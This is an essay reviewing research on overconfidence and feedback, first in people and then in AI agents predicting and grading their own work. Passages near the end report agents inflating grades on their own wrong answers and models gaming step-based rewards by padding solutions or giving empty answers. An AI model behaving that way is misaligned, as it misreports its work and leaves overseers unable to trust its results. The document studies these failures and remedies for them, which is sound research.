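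Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether events she rates at 80% happen 80% of the time or only 70%. She needs about 80 results to measure the rate to within 10 points. If she makes 80 forecasts today about events 25 years away, she won't have the answer until near the end of her career. A single war could also decide many of the forecasts together, so the 80 results might be equivalent to only a handful of independent ones. Short-range questions would give her faster practice, but being good at them doesn't guarantee that she is good at long-range ones.

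### When a delay helps

Students judge their own learning more accurately if they wait before judging it. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991), who discovered this "delayed-JOL effect" (JOL stands for "judgment of learning"), had students memorise pairs of words and rate how likely they were to recall the second word when they saw the first. When a student rated two pairs differently and later recalled only one, the one she recalled had the higher rating about 69% of the time if she had rated them immediately after studying them, and about 95% of the time if she had rated them a little later, after studying other pairs.

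Just after a student reads "candle–river", both words are still in her mind, so she feels that she knows the pair. If she rates it a few minutes later, she has to retrieve "river" from long-term memory, as she will in the test. Spellman and Bjork (1992) pointed out that delayed ratings may also be more accurate partly because successfully retrieving a word during the rating makes it easier to retrieve in the test. Either way, a student who waits to rate the pairs gets a better idea of which ones to study again.

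Performance during practice misleads people for a similar reason. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), some students read a passage four times, while others read it once and then tried three times to recall it. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered 83% of the passage and the others 71%. A week later, the rereaders remembered only 40% and the others 61%, although the rereaders had been more confident that they would remember it. An immediate test would have given both groups prompt, accurate feedback, but it would have wrongly made rereading look like the better way to study.

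Frequent feedback can have the same drawback in physical skills. Niu and Harvey describe a 1989 experiment in which Schmidt and colleagues had people practise a positioning movement. Some learned their errors after every attempt, and others only in summaries after 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Those with less frequent feedback did worse during practice but better once the feedback stopped. One explanation is that they had to put in more effort themselves.

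It is less clear whether delaying corrections helps people remember facts. Kulik and Kulik (1988) reviewed the research and found that immediate correction usually worked better in classrooms, while delayed correction often did in laboratory experiments. Delayed correction has an unfair advantage because it comes closer to the final test. When Metcalfe, Kornell and Finn (2009) removed this advantage, schoolchildren still learned vocabulary better from delayed corrections, but university students did equally well with both. Even when delay helps, the learner eventually gets the right answer, unlike a factory manager who never finds out which decision raised output.

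### Outcomes compared with feedback on method

An outcome shows that a judgment was wrong without showing how to improve it. Suppose a teacher predicts exam marks from three cues (past grades, coursework and absences), and one prediction is ten marks too high. She may have given any cue too much or too little weight, or the student may have had a bad day. Niu and Harvey report that people generally fail to learn such tasks from outcomes when there are more than two or three cues, and sometimes get worse. Telling the teacher how strongly each cue is related to exam marks works better. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) reviewed this research and concluded that such information about the task accounts for most of the improvement, while telling people about their own habits of judgment adds little.

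Self-assessment improves most when people see a summary of their confidence next to their results. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, gave people such a summary after each session of 200 questions, and nearly all the improvement came after the first session. Benson and Önkal (1992) compared several kinds of feedback on forecasts of American college football games. Showing people how well their stated probabilities had matched the results improved their calibration. A list of past forecasts and scores, from which they could have calculated this themselves, had little effect.

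Summaries do not always help. In Niu and Harvey's second experiment, people who received averages of their recent errors in forecasting inflation ended up about five points more overconfident than those who saw the figures one by one. The averages described their forecasts and not their confidence. Niu and Harvey think these people wrongly expected the summaries to improve their forecasts.

### What the explanations can account for

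The view that experience gives a biased sample fits the doctors and the anagram players, who lacked outcomes from the cases that mattered, but not the drivers or the shop managers, who saw all their own results. The drivers come closer to what learning theorists would expect, since their error shrank as results accumulated, but they learned much more slowly than a good algorithm would have. The managers showed no sign of learning.

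Overconfidence persisted even with weekly mileage reports and instant diagnoses, so delay can't be necessary for it. Delay may still do harm by giving people time to forget bad news, or a reason to call a failed forecast premature.

The view that people explain outcomes in their own favour best fits the managers' memories and the difference between students' estimates of themselves and of others. It fits the inflation forecasts less well, because two reports were enough to lower people's confidence, though these people may have cared little about being good at forecasting inflation. Heidhues and colleagues' model assumes a belief that never changes, which doesn't fit the drivers, who slowly revised theirs. A wish to impress an evaluator doesn't explain the drivers' answers either, because those answers were confidential.

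Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the truck study and varying the feedback at random. Some drivers would get their mileage immediately and others six weeks late. Within each group, some would see weekly figures and others ten-week averages, which contain less noise. Half the drivers would also see their past forecasts beside the results, so that they couldn't misremember what they had predicted. Some would predict a stranger's mileage instead of their own, with access to the stranger's record.

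If forgetting is the main problem, the written record should help most, especially when results come late. If drivers overestimate the noise, the averages should help, and drivers should be just as slow to learn about a stranger as about themselves. If they are protecting their opinion of themselves, they should judge the stranger accurately but keep overrating themselves whatever they see. With 272 drivers, the margin of error on the effect of the $10 offer was about 98 miles, so the trial would need roughly 1,000 drivers for each comparison of this kind to measure an effect to within 50 miles.

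## How well AI agents judge their own work and learn from its results

AI agents are easier to study than the truck drivers, who didn't answer most of the questions about their mileage. Researchers can ask a model to predict its success on hundreds of tasks, have it attempt them all, and then show it its results. Predictions also help show whether an agent is misjudging itself or hiding a failure, which the false reports described earlier left unclear. An agent that hasn't started a task has no failure to hide, so if it predicts more success than it achieves, it is probably misjudging itself.

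### Predictions before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects. The average task involved 107 lines of code in about four files. Another copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the first copy's chance of success. Some copies made this estimate before the work began, some while following it, and some after reading the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

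| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs in the patch | 61% | 62% | 47% |

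Gemini had the widest gap between predicted and actual success after the work, predicting 77% when it had completed 22% of the tasks. Its estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. Both before and after the work, all three models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by always answering "50%".

Confidence fell as the work went on, and three quarters of the way through, Claude was underconfident by 10 points. The drop was a poor guide to whether a task would succeed, because confidence fell about as far on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on the tasks that succeeded.

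### Why seeing the patch did not help

All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures when they reviewed the finished patch than when they had seen only the task. With so few successes, each AUROC is uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction, so the small decline could be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement one would expect from the extra information.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers judged the patch by how plausible it looked and stopped thinking about how hard the task was. In one task, the model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The reviewer that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, that the programmer would need to know an exact setting name without being able to look it up. The reviewer that saw the patch thought its logic was sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Students make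 a similar mistake when they rate how well they know a pair of words just after reading it.

The final reviewers also saw only the finished code, so they missed any signs of difficulty along the way. Because they couldn't run the code, they had little to judge it by except how it looked.

### Telling reviewers to look for bugs

Some reviewers were told to find problems in the patch before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, but a reviewer can get the same reduction by lowering every estimate equally, without learning anything about the patch. To better distinguish patches that work from those that fail, it has to lower its estimates more for the ones that fail.

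| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Fall in confidence on patches that worked | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in confidence on patches that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

GPT became less confident about everything. A standard statistical correction to its ordinary estimates cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the search for bugs. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the failures than for the successes, which suggests that they found real problems, although these differences could be due to chance.

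In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of working, but the fix failed. The reviewer that looked for bugs had given it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. Looking for bugs made reviews more than twice as expensive, at $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher, so the models' overconfidence doesn't seem to come from favouring their own work. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT completed more tasks than Gemini in the main experiment, so the higher ratings may reflect better patches.

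### The contract game

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict their own success. In the first, models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, but most could tell to some extent which tasks they would solve. Claude was the only family in which more capable models predicted their own success better.

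In the second experiment, models played a game in which they could learn from their results. Each game offered a model nine programming tasks, one at a time. The model saw each task, stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it wrote the program and immediately learned whether it had won or lost a dollar. If it declined, no money changed hands. It could still see its earlier offers, decisions and results. Over 512 games, the model could solve half of the tasks, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average. One that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of $4.50 a game.

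Nine offers can give a model good evidence that it is overconfident, because a contractor who really succeeded 85% of the time would have only about a 2% chance of failing at least four of eight jobs. The instructions also told the models that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the start and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. Yet every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, and most models became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

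A hypothetical model shows how profits can rise anyway. It sorts tasks into two equal groups and can solve 70% of the tasks in the more promising group and 30% of those in the other. It accepts a contract only if it estimates at least an 80% chance of success.

| | Early offers | Later offers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance, more promising tasks | 95% | 90% |
| Stated chance, less promising tasks | 85% | 75% |
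| Contracts accepted per 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Successes and failures | 50 and 50 | 35 and 15 |
| Profit | $0 | $20 |
| Overconfidence | 40 points | 32.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A small drop in confidence puts half the tasks below the model's threshold, and it would have failed most of those. The high threshold is essential, because a model that maximized average profit would accept any task it was more than 50% confident of completing, and so would still accept everything and earn nothing. An 80% threshold makes sense only if losing a dollar matters four times as much as winning one. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models were cautious in this way, though not necessarily to this degree.

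In this example, caution offsets overconfidence. If the model learned that its true chances were 70% and 30% but kept its threshold at 80%, it would decline everything and earn nothing again. Correcting an agent's self-assessment may therefore not improve its decisions unless its caution changes too.

The models' decisions closely followed their stated confidence, which suggests that the estimates were sincere. But each estimate came just before the decision in the same reply, so the model may only have been keeping the two consistent.

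In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every action. Asking for this estimate is better than asking whether the latest step was correct because, as Hathidara notes, many different steps can lead to a solution. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later completed, and more slowly on tasks they later failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

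Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence midway through Kaddour and colleagues' tasks. Those tasks were harder, and the confidence estimates came from a copy of the model that watched the work for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task may therefore depend on the task and the question asked as much as on the model.

### Results from later in 2026

AI companies have since replaced all of these models. More capable models can look less overconfident without getting better at judging their own work. If a model kept predicting a 73% chance of success while its actual success rate rose from 35% to 73%, its overconfidence would disappear, even if it still couldn't predict which tasks it would fail.

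No one seems to have published comparable figures for long software tasks with the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. But *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents on another set of tasks still predicted higher scores than they achieved. Giving them more information reduced the error, while more reasoning had almost no effect. The agents also tended to rely on a specialist model even when they would have done better answering themselves, so an agent can overrate its final score and still underrate its own ability compared with a tool's.

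Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, tested eight models that control a figure in simulated homes and offices. The simulation sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work without reporting an error. The models' forecasts of the final result improved as a task went on, but late in the task they increasingly overestimated how much they had done. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and missed it when finished work was undone.

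A study by Don Moore may provide a direct comparison with people. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes the study, in which people and language models guessed how other people had answered survey questions, then estimated their own and others' scores. Until 30 November 2026, the platform took forecasts of which group would prove more overconfident.

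### Lessons written after bad luck

The contract game kept every result in view, but most agents work on too many tasks for that. Many instead write short lessons about past attempts and read them before later attempts, which lets them learn without retraining. But an agent may mistake a chance event for a rule when it writes a lesson.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 256 invented office tasks, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. In one task's log, the first tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. In a scripted run, an agent chose the first tool and got a temporary error. That failure lowers the tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the second tool's 60%.

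A model read the record of this run and wrote a lesson using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a system that stores agents' lessons. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. On average, the 11 models in the study chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when they saw an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, and also when the lesson was written after a success.

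The lesson added no information to the log and the last result, which the new session already had. It also had little effect by itself, since the same lesson led to the worse tool only 0.2% of the time when the last run had succeeded. Nakayashiki didn't test whether mentioning the failure a second time would have had the same effect as the lesson.

Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. The effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the logs that included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. It was about 18 points in the other half, where an agent could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken.

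Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the scripted agent chose the worse tool and it happened to work, the models chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The wording of the instructions may explain why failures and lucky successes had different effects. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent a repeat, which implies that the agent did something wrong. The scripts may also have contributed, because the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

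Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions. The first added a request to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. The second used the same instruction after both successes and failures, and let the model say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Original instructions | Judge the decision | Same instruction for both | Irrelevant note |
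|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

With the original instructions, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool, whether the better one had succeeded or failed. The effect was about 5 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 3 for GPT-6 Luna. In one of its lessons, Opus described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Each model read only its own lessons, so we can't tell whether the affected models wrote worse lessons or read them less critically.

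The new instructions, which let a model answer "nothing needs to change", might also make it slower to notice when a tool has really broken. The tests didn't cover this, because the failure in every test was meaningless and ignoring it was right.

Other evidence suggests that agents often make little use of the content of their lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the notes of several kinds of agent. Replacing complete records of past attempts with irrelevant ones made the agents do much worse on most tasks. Replacing short lessons with irrelevant text, or even with meaningless symbols, usually made little difference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that many lessons were too vague to guide an action. Nakayashiki's models had only one choice to make, and the lesson was about that choice, so the 11.6% is probably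 higher than the rate at which a single lesson misleads an agent in ordinary work.

### When agents grade their own memories

Some agents store whole attempts and grade each one without knowing whether it was right. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that these grades are often too generous. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong factual answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

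A wrong answer with a good grade can influence an agent's later work in two ways. If the agent looks up its highest-graded attempts first, it will retrieve the wrong answer more often. If it looks up the most similar attempts whatever their grades, it will retrieve the answer no more often but will give it more weight. In either case, it may repeat the mistake in a new answer and grade that answer too generously as well.

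In one study, an agent that turns questions into database queries made mistakes 32% of the time when none of the attempts it had looked up were errors marked as correct, and 61% of the time when all of them were. In a straight-line fit to the results, the error rate rose by 3.8 percentage points for every additional tenth of the attempts that were wrong but marked as correct. The agent marked 90% of its correct queries as correct, but also 76% of its wrong ones.

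Suppose this agent starts with a clean memory and writes 100 queries, 32 of them wrong. It marks 24 of the wrong ones and 61 of the right ones as correct, so 28% of the queries it accepts are wrong. If it reuses those, the fitted line predicts that it will get 43% of the next batch wrong, and that 39% of the queries it accepts from that batch will be wrong. Over further rounds, the share of accepted queries that are wrong levels off at about 45%. In the real run, it was 42%. Reuse therefore raised this share by about half, but the agent's performance didn't collapse.

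A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first grade is too high by $b$, and the second grader repeats a share $\beta$ of that error. Averaging the two leaves an error of

$$\frac{1+\beta}{2}\,b.$$

A grader that repeats none of the error removes half of it, but one that repeats 80% removes only a tenth.

More capable models didn't solve this. The correlation between Haiku's stored grades and the truth was 0.22. Correcting the grades with GPT-5.4 raised the correlation to 0.32, while averaging the grades of three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes gave 0.27. When all three models agreed, they were right just 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81. Kaddour and colleagues found the same weakness in predictions made before the work. In 87% of cases, their three models agreed on whether a task would succeed, but only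 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The database agent could improve its memory without knowing the right answers. Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the grade of any query that crashed, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the queries they marked down were wrong, although the checks missed many others. These were the results on 1,534 questions:

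| Agent | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with its own grades | 54.0% |
| Memory with corrected grades | 56.9% |

Even the uncorrected memory was slightly better than no memory. Correcting the grades added 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Consequences that arrive weeks later

No published experiment seems to have varied only how long a language-model agent waits for its results. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied when agents wrote their lessons. Agents that waited until the end of an attempt succeeded 1.2 to 8.0 percentage points less often than agents that could also write lessons during it. But the results arrived no later, and the agents that waited worked from a summary, which may have left out useful details.

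*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated food wholesaler that a model supplies for 90 days. If the model buys too little and can't fill a restaurant's order, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. The model can prevent this by paying about two and a half times the usual price for emergency supplies. When shelves are empty, the sales records don't show what shoppers would have bought.

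The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in 859 simulated quarters. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of the models, $7,749, but a program that followed wholesalers' usual practices made $10,795.

Nine of the models played 323 quarters in which restaurants reacted to missed deliveries. In 69 of these, the model wrote down that orders were falling because of its own missed deliveries. It arranged emergency supplies for all six customers within three days of the note in only 12 of those 69. Grok 4.7 recorded the cause in 26 quarters but never acted that quickly. On day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it didn't arrange emergency supplies until day 71.

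The models had trouble both finding things out and acting on what they knew. In 107 of the 136 cases where they wrote down a forecast of demand for a product, they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. Beer game players similarly neglected orders they had written down.

In one run, Gemini 4 Argon identified the cause quickly because it had arranged emergency supplies for only two of its six customers on day 2. By day 10, those two were ordering as much as before, while the other four had cut their orders by about half. The model arranged emergency supplies for those four that morning. The hiring manager needed this kind of comparison, although the model hadn't chosen the first two customers at random.

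The researchers also ran each business with customers who never reacted to missed deliveries. After day 14, the models increased their use of emergency supplies by only 1.5 points more when customers reacted than when they didn't, and chance could explain the difference. Some models were already covering nearly every order by then, so they may have learned earlier or been cautious from the start.

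This comparison removes the penalty instead of making it arrive sooner, so it doesn't show how much harm the delay does. Bansal and colleagues could measure this by varying whether restaurants react after a day, a week or a month, while keeping the total loss the same. They could also ask the models to predict their profits, which would show whether delay affects self-assessment as well as decisions.

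### Which explanations fit

Delay can't have caused the overconfidence in the contract game, because results arrived immediately. Delay may have contributed to the wholesalers' problems, but many of the wholesalers failed to act even after they found the cause.

These results give little support to the idea that learners explain outcomes in their own favour. After a chance failure, a self-serving learner would blame bad luck. Nakayashiki's models more often faulted a sound decision, and they didn't treat a lucky success as proof of a good decision. But they were reading about a decision that someone else had scripted, and they might have judged their own more leniently, as Opus seems to have done when it blamed outside demand.

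The view that experience gives a biased sample fits the database agent well, except that the agent created the bias itself by recording failures as successes. The view fits the choice between tools less well, because the models that avoided a tool after one bad experience didn't lack other evidence. They could see hundreds of earlier runs but gave the latest one too much weight. Learning theorists' guarantees don't apply in these cases, because they are for algorithms that count every result by a fixed rule, which a model reading its own notes doesn't do.

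Training that rewards looking successful could explain why models grade their own wrong answers too highly and accept patches that look plausible. It is harder to see why such training would make Gemini predict 99% before starting work. Moore and Healy's account explains part of that overestimation, since the tasks were hard and Gemini had incomplete information about their difficulty. But a sensible forecaster who was unsure would have given a figure much closer to 50%. None of these experiments changed how the models were trained, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from training.

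## Training agents on outcomes, on steps, or on stated confidence

Researchers have to change an agent's training to find out how much of its overconfidence comes from that training. When the quality of the work takes a long time to show, they must either wait for the outcome or grade the work early. A program may fail only months later, when other people build on it, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model that wrote it. Early grading rewards whatever looks good to the grader, which may be how agents learn to overstate how good their work is. Even running tests can delay training, according to *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which also cites evidence that tests for coding agents pass some bad work and fail some good work.

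Researchers have proposed four remedies. Trainers can reward agents for stating their confidence accurately, grade each step, show evaluators simulated consequences before they rate the work, or reward each action based only on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of where it will lead.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Under ordinary training, a model that guesses correctly earns as much as one that knows the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ along with its answer and gave it the reward

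$$R = Y - (q-Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model therefore earns most by giving the answer that is most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

The reward needs both terms. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its larger penalties can make a deliberate mistake score higher than an honest attempt. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence would earn 0.

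Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to judge whether it had enough information to answer. They also trained the model separately on maths problems.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
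|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar sets of questions | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | With Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths, after training on maths | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty cut its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward itself. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before any training, and ordinary training increased it.

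An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model could be highly confident in several answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Both methods check each answer against a known one as soon as the model gives it, so neither has to handle delayed outcomes.

### Predicting how a whole task will end

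Hathidara applied the same idea to agents that learn only at the end of a task whether they have succeeded. At every step, the agent chooses an action and states its confidence $c$ that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, each step earns $r = 1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is now the result of the attempt, plus small rewards for things like using the right format. Under GRPO, the credit for a step in live training is

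$$(Y-\bar Y) + (r-\bar r),$$

where the bars mark averages over six attempts at the same task. The first part trains the agent to finish tasks and the second trains it to predict whether it will.

Hathidara first trained an agent on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training on the task reward alone left its AUROC at 0.559, little better than the untrained agent's 0.502. Adding any of six rewards for confidence raised it to between 0.82 and 0.88. Which formula was used seemed to matter little, since chance could explain the differences among the six.

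Part of this skill could come from noticing how far the attempt has got. The predictor from the first section, which uses only step count and output length, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on WebShop. After Hathidara adjusted for both, the trained agent's confidence still scored 0.81, compared with 0.51 before training. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, the adjusted figure was only 0.63.

Hathidara then trained an agent on its own live attempts at ALFWorld. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and it completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the fall came from the agent becoming less confident about everything. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Its AUROC over the first three steps improved less, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

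That improvement came mainly from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, rather than which attempts were failing. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at each of two tasks, and succeeds five times at the easy one and once at the hard one. If it always reports 83% confidence on the easy task and 17% on the hard one, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.83, even though its confidence is the same whether an attempt is going well or badly.

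When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same ALFWorld task, training did not clearly improve the AUROC, which was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. The agent did get better at predicting success at its first step, before it had seen the effect of any action. The way it was rewarded helps explain this, because if all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers the agent's confidence at every step, including the first, and teaches it only that the task is hard. It can learn to spot a failing attempt only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

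On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training helped the agent tell its attempts apart during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. An overseer could therefore use such an agent's confidence to decide which tasks to hand over, but should be wary of using it to decide when to step in. If the overseer can wait a few steps, training adds little even to the choice of which tasks to hand over, because the untrained ALFWorld agent sorted tasks almost as well by then.

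The method still needs the real outcome. In these simulations the outcome arrives within one attempt, but if it took a year, the trainer couldn't score the agent's confidence until then. Any faults in the test that decides the outcome also carry over into the scores.

### Grading each step

A trainer can instead reward the quality of the steps. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, trained a small agent on ALFWorld with help from JEV, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. JEV read each attempt from beginning to end and scored every action, and the researchers added these scores to the credit GRPO assigns for the final result.

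| What the agent was rewarded for | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Final result only | 72.8% |
| Final result, plus JEV's view of whether the task would succeed after each action | 69.3% |
| Final result, plus JEV's view of whether each action helped | 82.9% |

Whether the grading helped or did harm depended on how the question was worded. JEV scored useful actions only 0.05 higher than pointless ones when it judged whether the task would succeed, because every action in an attempt shares the same ending. The gap was 0.36 when it judged whether each action had helped.

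JEV completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself. It often took an easy step too soon, such as putting a mug on the table before heating it. Such a mistake is easier to see once its consequences are known, which may be why JEV was better at grading than at choosing actions. The grading cost $22 to $30 per training run. The delay remained, because JEV could read the whole attempt only after it ended.

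Agents can also grade themselves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had an agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment added 0.1 to the reward and a negative one subtracted 0.1. A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 86.7% to 96.9%. Nearly half of that gain came from writing the assessments during the task, without counting them in the reward.

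This reward is risky for an overconfident learner. If completing the task earns 1, an agent that praises itself at 20 steps in a row earns 2 without completing it. Wang and colleagues warn that using the assessments too early can amplify poor judgments. They ignored the assessments for the first 40 rounds of training, gave them full weight from round 50 to round 70, and phased them out by round 80.

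Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, avoid using a judge's opinion to score the process. They give each attempt a penalty of

$$(1-Y) + (1-Q),$$

where $Q$ reflects the attempt's length, its invalid actions, any repeated loops and how late the first mistake came. They don't retrain the model. They use the score to decide which written lessons from past attempts the agent should reuse, by running the same task with and without the lessons and crediting them with the difference. Average success on three sets of tasks was 4.5 percentage points higher than with the best rival method for one model, and 8.6 points higher for another. A well-written report can't reduce the number of invalid actions, though a score like this could penalise useful exploration.

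### When step graders are wrong

Long attempts are the hardest to grade, and trainers need the most help with them. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of attempts, models' accuracy at judging steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and their accuracy at finding the first mistake fell by 11 to 22. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested graders on whole attempts, and several did worse than chance when the record was longer than 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. Graders also often preferred agents that used tools unnecessarily to agents that simply gave the answer.

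Training can turn such mistakes into habits. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that when step scores were the only reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward could approach its maximum while accuracy stayed near zero. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), models trained only on step scores learned to give empty or nonsensical answers, or to write a single step and stop. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models padded their solutions with extra steps under some reward rules and cut them to one step under another. Padding raises the reward if the reward is the average score per step. A solution with one wrong step out of four scores 75%, but adding 12 trivial, correct steps raises the score to 94%.

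These failures occurred on maths problems, where checking the final answer would have exposed them. All the successful methods described above keep the final result in the reward and use step scores as a supplement. This protects against an agent that gets high step scores without reaching the right result, but the trainer again has to wait for that result.

Better graders would also help. If an attempt has two mistakes in ten steps, a grader that calls every step correct is right 80% of the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains graders with a reward that multiplies their success at passing correct steps by their success at catching mistakes, so a grader that calls every step correct gets 1 × 0 = 0 for its step judgments. Graders also have to look at the steps. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a model reading only the request and the final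 reply couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged, but the same model could when told to check each step.

Some graders try to predict the final result from the work so far, which would shorten the wait for feedback. *Before the Rollout Ends* found that these predictions can become unreliable when the agent or the software around it changes. This is a serious limitation in training, because training changes the agent.

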